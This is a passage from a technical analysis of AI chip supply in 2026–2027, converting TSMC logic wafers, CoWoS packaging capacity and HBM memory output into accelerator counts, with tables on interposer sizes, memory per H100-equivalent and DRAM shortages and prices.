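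The same method gives rough wafer counts for late 2026. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, and 张 reports that N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue, N3 33% and N5 28%. Wafers made up around 84% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). If that share and Epoch AI's 2025 wafer prices still hold, TSMC shipped about 650,000 N3 wafers and 630,000 N5 wafers in the quarter.

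The N3 figure is probably too high. It would mean a rise of more than 60% in three quarters, before any of the new N3 fabs TSMC has announced begins production. Higher prices probably explain part of the excess, and at $22,000 per wafer the estimate drops to about 590,000. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) gives TSMC's total shipments as 4.476 million wafers across all nodes, about 10% more than in the previous quarter. Dollar revenue rose 16%, so the average price per wafer increased, partly because N2 makes up more of the mix.

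The best available number for N2 is a capacity estimate from Tom's Hardware of about 90,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026. It is inferred from TSMC's 2026 statement that N2 capacity in its first year would be 45% higher than that of the original N3 process, and from press reports of about 60,000 N3 wafer starts a month at the end of 2023. Any error in the reported N3 figure would cause a proportional error in the N2 estimate.

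TSMC also expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027, as 张 reports. Much of that expansion is already in place. If capacity climbed steadily from near zero to 90,000 wafers a month during 2026, the year's total was about 540,000. Running the same lines at 90,000 a month throughout 2027 would double that total without any new machines.

### Building new lines

AI companies can get more wafers if TSMC builds new lines. The immediate obstacle is cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues argue that for about two years from March 2026, TSMC will have too little cleanroom space to meet N3 demand.

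TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for N3, and the plan from its October 2026 earnings call has these starting dates for volume production:

- a fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027
- the second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027
- another Tainan fab in the first half of 2028
- the second fab in Japan in 2028

Accelerators that must be running by the end of 2027 need their logic dies finished by about mid-June. Only the first Tainan fab could contribute by then, and it would still be increasing its output.

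TSMC can increase N3 output sooner by converting N5 lines. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 reuses 85–90% of N5's tools and that one site in Tainan has four production phases for each node, which makes conversion fairly easy. But Blackwell still needs N5 wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. A check that adds the converted lines to N3 supply must also subtract them from N5 supply.

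Running existing lines harder and moving some N3 process steps to other fabs bring smaller gains. TSMC is also shifting capacity among N7, N5 and N3. These measures help for a year or so, but each line has limited spare capacity.

Older factories could in principle make AI chips. Patel's interviewer suggested going back to 7 nm lines, perhaps at half the performance per unit of wafer area. Patel agreed that this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he expected a much larger loss because large models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. He noted that Blackwell can be about 20 times faster than the previous generation at running some models, even though both use the N5 family. That comparison shows how much design matters apart from the node, but it doesn't establish how well a modern design would perform at 7 nm.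 Counting an N7 wafer as half an N3 wafer in a scenario would therefore require further evidence.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

AI companies can also outbid the makers of other products for N3 capacity. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek use N3 for phone processors, and Apple and Intel use it for PC chips. Outbidding them requires no new construction, and weaker phone sales may already be starting to free capacity. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that phone makers were still placing orders based on slight sales growth, although rising memory prices pointed to a fall of more than 10%.

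Their estimates show how much a transfer could yield in 2026:

| Share of phone N3 wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubins | or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

At the same rate, all 437,000 phone wafers would make about 2.8 million Rubins. The industry can switch those wafers from phones to Rubins only once, so a scenario in which output keeps multiplying needs a new source of wafers the following year.

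The capacity that AI can take over from other products is also shrinking. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use 86% of N3 output in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to N2. In the same month, Patel went further and said that no more capacity could be shifted from phones and PCs. His claim is hard to reconcile with his own firm's estimates for 2026, but it is reasonable for the period he was discussing, which runs to 2030.

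Phone makers' move to N2 doesn't make N2 wafers available to AI straight away either. Patel expects Apple to take most N2 output in 2026 and close to half in 2027. If Apple then cut its orders, Nvidia couldn't use the spare wafers for Rubin, because Rubin is designed for N3 and redesigning a chip for N2 takes more than a year. AMD could use some of them for the MI400.

TSMC's preferences also limit the transfer. According to Patel, the company would rather give wafers to makers of CPUs than to makers of AI accelerators, because it sees CPU demand as steadier. He gives the example of Amazon, which uses N3 for both its Graviton CPUs and its Trainium accelerators. He doesn't expect TSMC to drop Apple, but he thinks it may give Apple somewhat fewer wafers than it orders, since Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too many and cut back later in the year.

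## Converting chips into advanced packaging capacity

Finished logic dies still need a place on a packaging line, and the industry counts those lines in wafers too. A CoWoS wafer is a 300 mm disc of interposers. The conversion resembles the one for logic:

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

An interposer has to be larger than the combined area of everything that sits on it, so a wafer holds far fewer interposers than chips. The number of interposers per wafer changes with each product generation.

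### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L follow the same order of work and differ in what the interposer is made of.

In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC prints the interposer's wiring with lithography, so the reticle limit applies here too. An interposer larger than one reticle needs several exposures joined at their edges, a process called stitching. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes how TSMC stitched four masks to reach about 2,500 mm², or three reticles. More stitching would slow production and make the edges harder to align, and a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. TSMC now stops at 3.3 reticles for CoWoS-S.

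CoWoS-L replaces the single piece of silicon with small silicon bridges set in moulding compound:

1. TSMC builds vertical copper connections on a carrier wafer and places tested bridges between them.
2. It fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat.
3. It adds a layer of copper wiring, then bonds the logic dies and memory stacks on top.
4. It encapsulates them, adds wiring and solder bumps underneath, and cuts the wafer.

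Fine silicon wiring is then needed only where dies exchange data, and a defect ruins one small bridge instead of a whole interposer. Hu and colleagues built a test package with more than ten bridges under three logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

Nvidia used CoWoS-S for the H100 and moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell. Jensen Huang said the company would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. But conversion takes time. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. A total for both can therefore show spare capacity that Blackwell couldn't use.

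Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 95–99% for CoWoS-S. Yields for CoWoS-L started lower, but a mask change had fixed the main problem by late 2024.

### Packages per wafer

The number of packages per wafer follows from the footprint of the dies and memory stacks. The H100 has one 814 mm² die and six memory positions. The unused position in the 80 GB version still takes up room, since SemiAnalysis notes that it can hold a dummy die. At 11 by 11 mm per stack, with three on each side of the die, everything fits in a rectangle of 48 by 33 mm, or about 1,700 mm² with gaps. A straight grid inside the usable part of the wafer, 294 mm across, holds 28 to 30 of these. (The edge formula used for logic dies is too rough for shapes this large. For Blackwell it gives 12 where 16 fit.)

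Blackwell needs nearly twice the interposer area. TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), found two dies close to the reticle limit and eight memory stacks. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives 2,831 mm² for the B200's interposer. TSMC describes its first CoWoS-L product as 3.5 reticles, which would be up to 3,000 mm². The B300 has the same basic layout, so 14 to 16 interposers should fit on a wafer.

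Rubin's interposer area has to be estimated. It comes to about 3,200 mm² if Rubin has eight memory stacks, its logic area matches Dean's projection, and the interposer grows from Blackwell's in proportion to the silicon on it. The upper bound is the largest interposer that TSMC makes in volume, which is 5.5 reticles, or 4,719 mm² according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*.

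The last column assumes a packaging yield of 97%, as in the logic calculation.

| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | CoWoS wafers per million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,700 mm² | 28–30 | 34,000–37,000 |
| B300 | 2,800–3,000 mm² | 14–16 | 64,000–74,000 |
| Rubin, low estimate | about 3,200 mm² | 13 | 79,000 |
| Rubin, upper bound | 4,719 mm² | 9 | 115,000 |

A million B300s therefore need more CoWoS wafers than logic wafers, roughly 69,000 compared with 47,000. The number of CoWoS wafers needed per unit of computing power still falls with each generation. Supplying a million H100e requires about 36,000 CoWoS wafers using H100s, 28,000 using B300s, and 13,000 to 19,000 using Rubins at Dean's projected speed.

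Nvidia also counts dies in its rack names. Its first Rubin rack is called NVL144 but holds 72 packages, as SemiAnalysis points out, so it needs 72 interposers.

### What happens when interposers grow

TSMC plans to enlarge its interposers from 5.5 reticles, now in production, to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The 14-reticle version measures about 12,020 mm², larger than a CD.

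Suppose a packaging line makes 100,000 wafers of B300s a month, at 15 packages per wafer and 97% yield. That is about 1.5 million packages. TSMC then doubles the line to 200,000 wafers, and the result depends on what the customers order:

| Product on the doubled line | Packages per wafer | Packages a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 15 | 2.9 million | +100% |
| Rubin, low estimate | 13 | 2.5 million | +73% |
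| 5.5-reticle package | 9 | 1.7 million | +20% |
| 9.5-reticle package | 5 | 1.0 million | −33% |
| 14-reticle package | 3 | 0.6 million | −60% |

The numbers in the last rows fall faster than the growth in area alone would suggest, because big squares fit badly on a round wafer. A wafer holds two 14-reticle interposers in a straight grid, or three if TSMC staggers them. Three cover about half the wafer.

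But fewer packages per wafer needn't mean less computing power. Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) describes the 14-reticle package as holding about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. A wafer with three of these packages holds about 30 large dies, the same as a wafer of 15 B300s, but 60 memory stacks instead of 120. For scenarios that run past 2027, the number of large dies per CoWoS wafer is probably a steadier coefficient than the number of packages.

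Customers also don't have to use the largest package TSMC offers. Foundry planning for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra still assumes two dies per package, according to a Commercial Times report cited by TrendForce, despite rumours of four dies and 16 memory stacks. A forecaster who takes package sizes straight from TSMC's roadmap may therefore underestimate how many accelerators the packaging lines can make.

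### CoWoS capacity by year

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so every figure below is an outside estimate. Epoch AI collected the first four rows from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes, and the last two come from mid-2026 reports.

| Year-end | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026, earlier estimates | 90,000–110,000 |
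| 2026, newer estimates | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 |

TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), citing Economic Daily News, gives the newer range for 2026. The range fits a DigiTimes report, summarised in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, that TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but will pass 130,000. One converted display factory in Tainan should provide more than 40,000 of these by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

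*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relays "market chatter" of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. The Chinese summary adds that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. But in September 2026, TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reported that TSMC would reach 260,000 only at the end of 2028.

TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports TSMC's forecast that CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which allows a rough check. Five years of 80% growth is a 19-fold increase, so a capacity of 200,000 in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022. That is plausible given the 13,000–16,000 estimated for 2023. The forecast doesn't rule out 260,000 in 2027, since TSMC said "more than" 80%.

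Two reports from October 2026 seem to differ more sharply. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites China Times figures of over 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 and 227,000. The first pair implies growth of about 54%, and the second more than 100%. The most likely explanation is that 106,000 is an average for the year. TrendForce (2026) reports that institutional investors project about 1.3 million units for 2026, evidently wafers, an average of about 108,000 a month.

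Checking a compute forecast requires the total packaging capacity for the year. Multiplying the year-end monthly rate by twelve overstates that total when capacity is growing. For 2025, this method gives about 840,000 wafers, while assuming a steady rise through the year gives about 645,000. For 2027, a steady rise from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month gives about 2 million, the same as the investors' projection.

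Estimates also differ in whether they include outside packaging firms. The report that TrendForce's 120,000–140,000 figure for TSMC comes from adds 50,000–60,000 for these firms, which brings the industry total to near 200,000 in 2026. That total is easy to mistake for the figure for TSMC alone in 2027.

The outside firms' share looks too high for 2026 in any case. *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites a forecast by DIGITIMES's research arm that the two largest outside firms will need capacity for 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. That works out to only about 7,000 a month in 2026. DIGITIMES expects those two firms to have capacity for 65,000 a month by the end of 2027, so the 50,000–60,000 figure may be a year early.

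### Who gets the wafers, and the new demand from CPUs

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, about 59% of supply, while Google's TPUs used 81,000 and AMD used 55,000. JP Morgan's estimate for AMD is similar, but its estimate for Google's partner Broadcom is higher, at 96,000, possibly because Broadcom also makes chips for other customers.

Expectations for 2026 have risen. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces a Morgan Stanley table from late 2025 that allocates a million wafers for 2026, including 595,000 to Nvidia, 150,000 to Broadcom and 105,000 to AMD. Analyst estimates in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* put total CoWoS demand at about 1.4 million wafers in 2026 and 2.7 million in 2027. Nvidia's share falls from 53% to 46% between those years, although its wafers increase to 1.2 million.

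DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027. Adding the 466,000 wafers at outside firms gives 2.63 million, so the gap between 2.165 million and 2.7 million probably comes more from which firms are counted than from different expectations of demand.

Much of the growth comes from server CPUs, which until recently made little use of these lines. AMD's upcoming EPYC Venice processor combines several small dies that need fast connections, and Digital Citizen reports an estimate of 270,000 CoWoS wafers for it in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. Those 270,000 wafers could instead carry almost 4 million B300s. Nvidia's Vera CPU adds about 5 million units in 2027. Vera accompanies Rubin, so a scenario that includes Rubin systems also has to count Vera's packaging.

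According to 聯合新聞網, AMD and Nvidia both plan to split the packaging of these CPUs between TSMC and outside firms. Anyone checking a forecast should still subtract the capacity TSMC will use for its share before dividing the rest among accelerators.

The DIGITIMES forecast can also be used to test the coefficients. It projects shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packages. That is 22.3 million packages from 2.165 million wafers, or about 10 per wafer. The true figure for accelerators is somewhat higher, because CPUs use some of the wafers, and is within the range calculated above for Blackwell and Rubin.

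### Substitutes and when they add volume

**Outside packaging firms** can add the most capacity before 2028. ASE, including its subsidiary SPIL, should reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Amkor should reach 20,000. They have their own bridge-based processes similar to CoWoS-L. DIGITIMES attributes their growth in 2027 mainly to the Venice and Vera CPUs, so they add to accelerator supply largely indirectly, by packaging CPUs that would otherwise use capacity at TSMC.

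TSMC is also outsourcing some of the work. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States, with output rising from the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware notes that interposers are only one step. Testing could also limit output, since Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

Intel's EMIB puts silicon bridges directly into the package substrate instead of using an interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that capacity for its newest version, EMIB-T, will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2027 figure is at most a tenth of the CoWoS capacity TSMC should have by then. Amazon plans to use a version of EMIB for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use one for its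 TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when responding to competition from EMIB in July 2026.

**Panel-level packaging** uses rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges than round wafers, an advantage for 14-reticle packages. TSMC calls its version CoPoS, for chip-on-panel-on-substrate. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 to 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman generation as the first customer. Tom's Hardware places CoPoS in the 2030s. On either schedule, CoPoS adds no capacity to a scenario that ends in 2027. AMD plans to use a panel process from the Taiwanese firm Powertech for Venice in the second half of 2027, which could free some wafer-based packaging lines.

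TSMC's 3D stacking process, SoIC, bonds logic dies on top of one another, so more silicon fits on the same interposer area. It doesn't replace CoWoS, because the stacked dies still need an interposer to connect them to HBM. SoIC capacity is small. Tom's Hardware cites DigiTimes estimates of nearly 10,000 SoIC wafers a month at one site and about 12,000 more at another. TSMC expects SoIC capacity to grow by 90% a year through 2027. Designs that stack more dies would need more logic wafers per CoWoS wafer.

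## Converting chips into high-bandwidth memory

The last part of the package is its memory, and here the published numbers don't match up. Chip designers list gigabytes per accelerator, while the three HBM makers mostly disclose revenue. Epoch AI's conversion starts from the designers' side:

gigabytes of HBM = packages × gigabytes per package ÷ packaging yield

A million B300s with 288 GB each need about 297 million gigabytes at a packaging yield of 97%.

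A second step turns gigabytes into DRAM wafers:

DRAM wafers = gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes of working HBM per wafer

No maker publishes the last number, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the way a stack is built.

### Inside a memory stack

A stack's capacity equals the number of DRAM dies on top of its base die multiplied by the capacity of each. Rubin has eight stacks of 36 GB, or 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. With 12 dies per stack, each die holds 3 GB.

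Taller stacks have lower yields because every added layer can fail. If, for illustration, each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-high stacks work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. A fault in the top layer also wastes the good dies below it. The makers keep their actual yields secret. In October 2026, SK Hynix said that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target, but it gave no percentage (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*).

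A stack that works can also be too slow for the customer. The HBM4 standard specifies up to 8 gigabits per second on each of 2,048 connections. Nvidia wanted about 11, which Chiam and colleagues described in March 2026 as hard to reach at acceptable yields. By September, Nvidia had lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). That works out to about 9.4 gigabits per second per connection. Nvidia hasn't explained the change, but it probably increased the usable supply, because more stacks should pass at the lower speed.

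### From gigabytes to DRAM wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. HBM's vertical wires and wide interface take up silicon that could otherwise store data, and stacking causes further losses. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to have larger dies and more wiring steps than earlier generations, which will limit output, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

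We can test the ratio by combining two separate estimates. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total DRAM demand of about 396 billion gigabits in 2026, of which HBM is about 35 billion, or 9%. TrendForce estimates that HBM takes 23% of the three large makers' DRAM wafer output this year, as reported in IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). If HBM is 9% of the bits and 23% of the wafers, each HBM bit takes about three times the wafer area of an ordinary DRAM bit. This result is approximate because the first estimate covers all DRAM and the second leaves out smaller makers.

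Die size gives a rough estimate of gigabytes per wafer. About 520 dies of 11 by 11 mm fit on a wafer. Patel puts the width of an HBM4 stack at up to 13 mm, which reduces the count to about 440. At 3 GB per die, a wafer carries 1,300 to 1,560 GB before losses. If 70% of the dies end up in working stacks, 900 to 1,100 GB rem
ains, so 1,000 GB per wafer is a reasonable round figure. The 70% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it.

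At that rate, a million B300s need about 300,000 DRAM wafers, compared with 47,000 logic wafers and 69,000 CoWoS wafers. The industry also makes far more DRAM wafers than advanced logic wafers. HBM demand of 35 billion gigabits (4.4 billion gigabytes) in 2026 would take about 4.4 million wafers. If that is 23% of the three makers' output, they produce about 19 million DRAM wafers a year.

AI servers use ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Each Nvidia Vera CPU has 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as the previous generation, and serves two Rubin GPUs, which adds 768 GB per GPU. Ordinary DRAM needs a quarter to a third as much wafer area per bit as HBM, so this memory takes as many wafers as 190 to 260 GB of HBM. Counting only the 288 GB of HBM in each Rubin package therefore misses 40% or more of the DRAM wafer area needed for a Rubin system.

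### Memory per accelerator

The table lists the memory in each package and divides it by the package's computing power. It uses the B300's figure of 2.5 H100e for the B200 as well. For Rubin, it uses both Dean's projected factor of 6 and a factor of 8.2 from Nvidia's later specifications. TechRadar gives 130 petaFLOP per second of dense 8-bit arithmetic for a board of eight Rubins, or about 16 per chip, compared with 2 for an H100.

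| Accelerator | HBM per package | Relative to H100 | HBM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.8 | 141 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 2.4 | 77 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3.6 | 115 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 3.6 | 35–48 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, early plan | over 1,000 GB | about 14 | no figure |
| Rubin Ultra, leanest version tested | 192 GB | 2.4 | no figure |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 5.4 | no figure |

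The early figure for Rubin Ultra follows from Chiam and colleagues' statement that the chip would have about four times Rubin's memory. The figure for the version with the least memory comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, and the AMD figure comes from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. Google's TPU v8AX and Amazon's Trainium3 also increase memory, using 12-high stacks instead of the previous generation's 8-high ones.

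A package can use more DRAM than its advertised capacity. Nvidia now lists 2 terabytes of memory for its board of eight Rubins, down from 2.3, or about 250 GB per chip. TechRadar suggests that each chip has either smaller stacks or one disabled stack. Seven stacks of 36 GB make 252 GB, which fits the second explanation. If the eighth stack is real but faulty, the package still used 288 GB of DRAM.

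### Units that hide or exaggerate the rise

Memory per package rose 3.6-fold from the H100 to the B300, but memory per H100e rose only about 1.4-fold because the B300 is also faster. With Rubin, memory per H100e drops to about half the H100's level. The memory a scenario needs therefore depends on both the unit it uses and the chip generation it assumes. The next table shows millions of gigabytes of HBM, including packaging losses.

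| Quantity in the scenario | Built as H100s | Built as B300s | Built as Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million packages | 82 | 297 | 297 |
| 1 million H100e | 82 | 119 | 36–49 |
| 1 GW of site power | 59 | 106 | no figure |

A forecast that counts packages misses the whole 3.6-fold rise in memory per package, and one that counts gigawatts misses a rise of about 1.8-fold in memory per gigawatt. A forecast in H100e misses a 1.4-fold rise in memory per H100e between the H100 and the B300. After the B300 the error reverses, so a forecaster who still allows 80 GB per H100e in 2027 would overstate the memory for Rubins by a factor of about two.

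The largest exaggeration comes from multiplying a number of H100e by the memory of a current package. If a scenario adds 10 million H100e, that is equivalent to 4 million B300s, which need 1.2 billion GB of memory, or at most 1.7 million Rubins, which need 0.5 billion GB. Multiplying 10 million by the 288 GB in a current package gives 2.9 billion GB instead. The number format also affects the conversion. Counting a B300 as 7.6 H100e, which compares its 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, makes memory per H100e appear to fall to 38 GB even though the chip hasn't changed.

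Rubin's lower ratio eases the pressure on memory makers, but it doesn't mean AI models need less memory per unit of arithmetic. Agents with long contexts still need a lot of memory.

### How much HBM the makers supply

Epoch AI bases its supply estimates on Micron's statements that the HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To get quarterly figures, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by its market share. The quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025.

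The quarterly figure fell from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, partly because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent around 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. Epoch AI reasonably trusts its annual totals more than its figure for any single quarter.

Over those two years, a few buyers took a growing share of HBM. Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, and its share rose from 46% to 69%. In the last quarter of 2025, the four largest designers took 97% of supply. HBM made up 60% of what they spent on chip components that year.

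HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, costs roughly $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). At that price, $35 billion buys 2.9 billion gigabytes, and at $15 per gigabyte it buys 2.3 billion. If the 4.4 billion gigabytes implied for 2026 is right, supply grew by 50% to 90% in a year. Those 4.4 billion gigabytes would be enough for about 15 million packages with 288 GB each.

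The revenue method is less reliable for 2026 because market shares are shifting. Nomura data in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) put SK Hynix at almost half of the market, down from 57% in older figures, and the broker Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. Dividing the same SK Hynix revenue by a 48% share instead of 57% gives a market estimate 19% higher.

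### What "sold out" means

On 28 October 2026, SK hynix announced that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Samsung said the next day that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and was still getting requests for more. It expects supply to stay tight in 2028.

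These claims are weaker than they sound. SK Hynix's long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and "sold out" also counts volumes still under negotiation. Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so "twice supply" may overstate real demand. SK Hynix says the requests reflect specific purchasing plans, and its contracts include deposits to hold customers to their commitments. Neither company gave a figure in gigabytes.

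Both companies say they have settled volumes and prices for 2027. If a scenario has one AI company suddenly tripling its accelerator purchases that year, most of the extra memory would have to come from other customers' contracts.

### The DRAM shortage and prices

The shortage extends to all DRAM because HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same wafers. Patel traces it to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building factories. Prices recovered slowly, and the makers started new plants only after AI demand had pushed prices up sharply. Those plants won't add much supply before late 2027 or 2028.

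Much of the effect has fallen on phones and PCs. In March 2026, Patel estimated that the price of ordinary memory had risen from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 GB. Cheaper phones are affected more because memory is a larger part of their cost. His analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo halving their production of low-end and mid-range models.

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, then more slowly, without falling before the end of 2027. It forecasts that the average HBM price will rise by 121% in 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). HBM4 would rise from $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50. The same 288 GB of memory in one Rubin would then cost $6,900 to $12,700 instead of about $4,700.

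Revenue therefore no longer tracks volume. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafer output to rise from 23% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. If total wafer output and gigabytes per wafer stayed level, HBM volume would grow by about 30%, but at prices 121% higher, revenue would nearly triple. A forecaster who added that revenue to the $18 billion and $35 billion series would conclude that the makers could supply almost three times as many accelerators.

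SK Hynix's published results show the same gap. Its revenue rose 32% from the second to the third quarter of 2026. But it shipped only about 10% more DRAM by capacity, while the average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. When prices move this fast, a check should use gigabytes, stacks or wafer shares, or at least divide revenue growth by price growth.

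### Putting less memory in each chip

The quickest way to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory is to put less in each one. The 4.4 billion gigabytes for 2026 would fill about 10 million packages of 432 GB, 15 million of 288 GB, or 22 million of 192 GB.

Companies are already considering this. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) describes tests of Rubin Ultra versions with sharply reduced memory, and *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports the switch to 8-high stacks. Rubin itself may be different, as *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) cites a DigiTimes report that most Rubin products will keep 12-high memory.

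An 8-high stack holds a third less than a 12-high stack of dies with the same capacity, but SK Hynix expects the larger capacity of HBM4E dies to offset much of that reduction. If an HBM4E die holds 4 GB, an 8-high stack holds 32 GB, only 11% less than a 12-high HBM4 stack.

Spreading the same DRAM over more stacks takes more base dies and assembly work. TrendForce estimates that 8-high HBM will cost 10–20% more per gigabit than 12-high, because each base die supports fewer DRAM layers.

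The drawback for users is that a large model needs more chips when each chip has less memory. A rack of 72 Rubins with 288 GB each holds 20.7 terabytes. A model and working data that fill that rack would need 108 chips with 192 GB each. Reducing memory per package therefore raises a scenario's H100e count more than it raises the number of large models the scenario can run. If a scenario depends on millions of AI copies working at once, the reduction helps much less than one would expect from the package count.

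### Using ordinary DRAM instead

Ordinary DRAM gives three to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, so Patel's interviewer asked whether accelerators could use it instead. Slower answers might be acceptable for agents that work alone for hours.

Patel's main objection is bandwidth. A chip can connect to memory only along its edges. An HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 connections, each running at about 10 gigabits per second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DDR5 fits 64 to 128 connections in the same space and carries 64 to 128 gigabytes per second. With 20 to 40 times less bandwidth, the chip's arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting for data.

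He also argues that nobody wants slow models. He estimates that an AI company could already cut its price by a factor of four or five by running a model at half speed on existing HBM chips, but none has done so. This argument could weaken if the shortage gets worse, since customers who can't get fast answers may accept slow ones. Even then, running HBM chips at half speed looks like a better first step than building new chips around DDR5.

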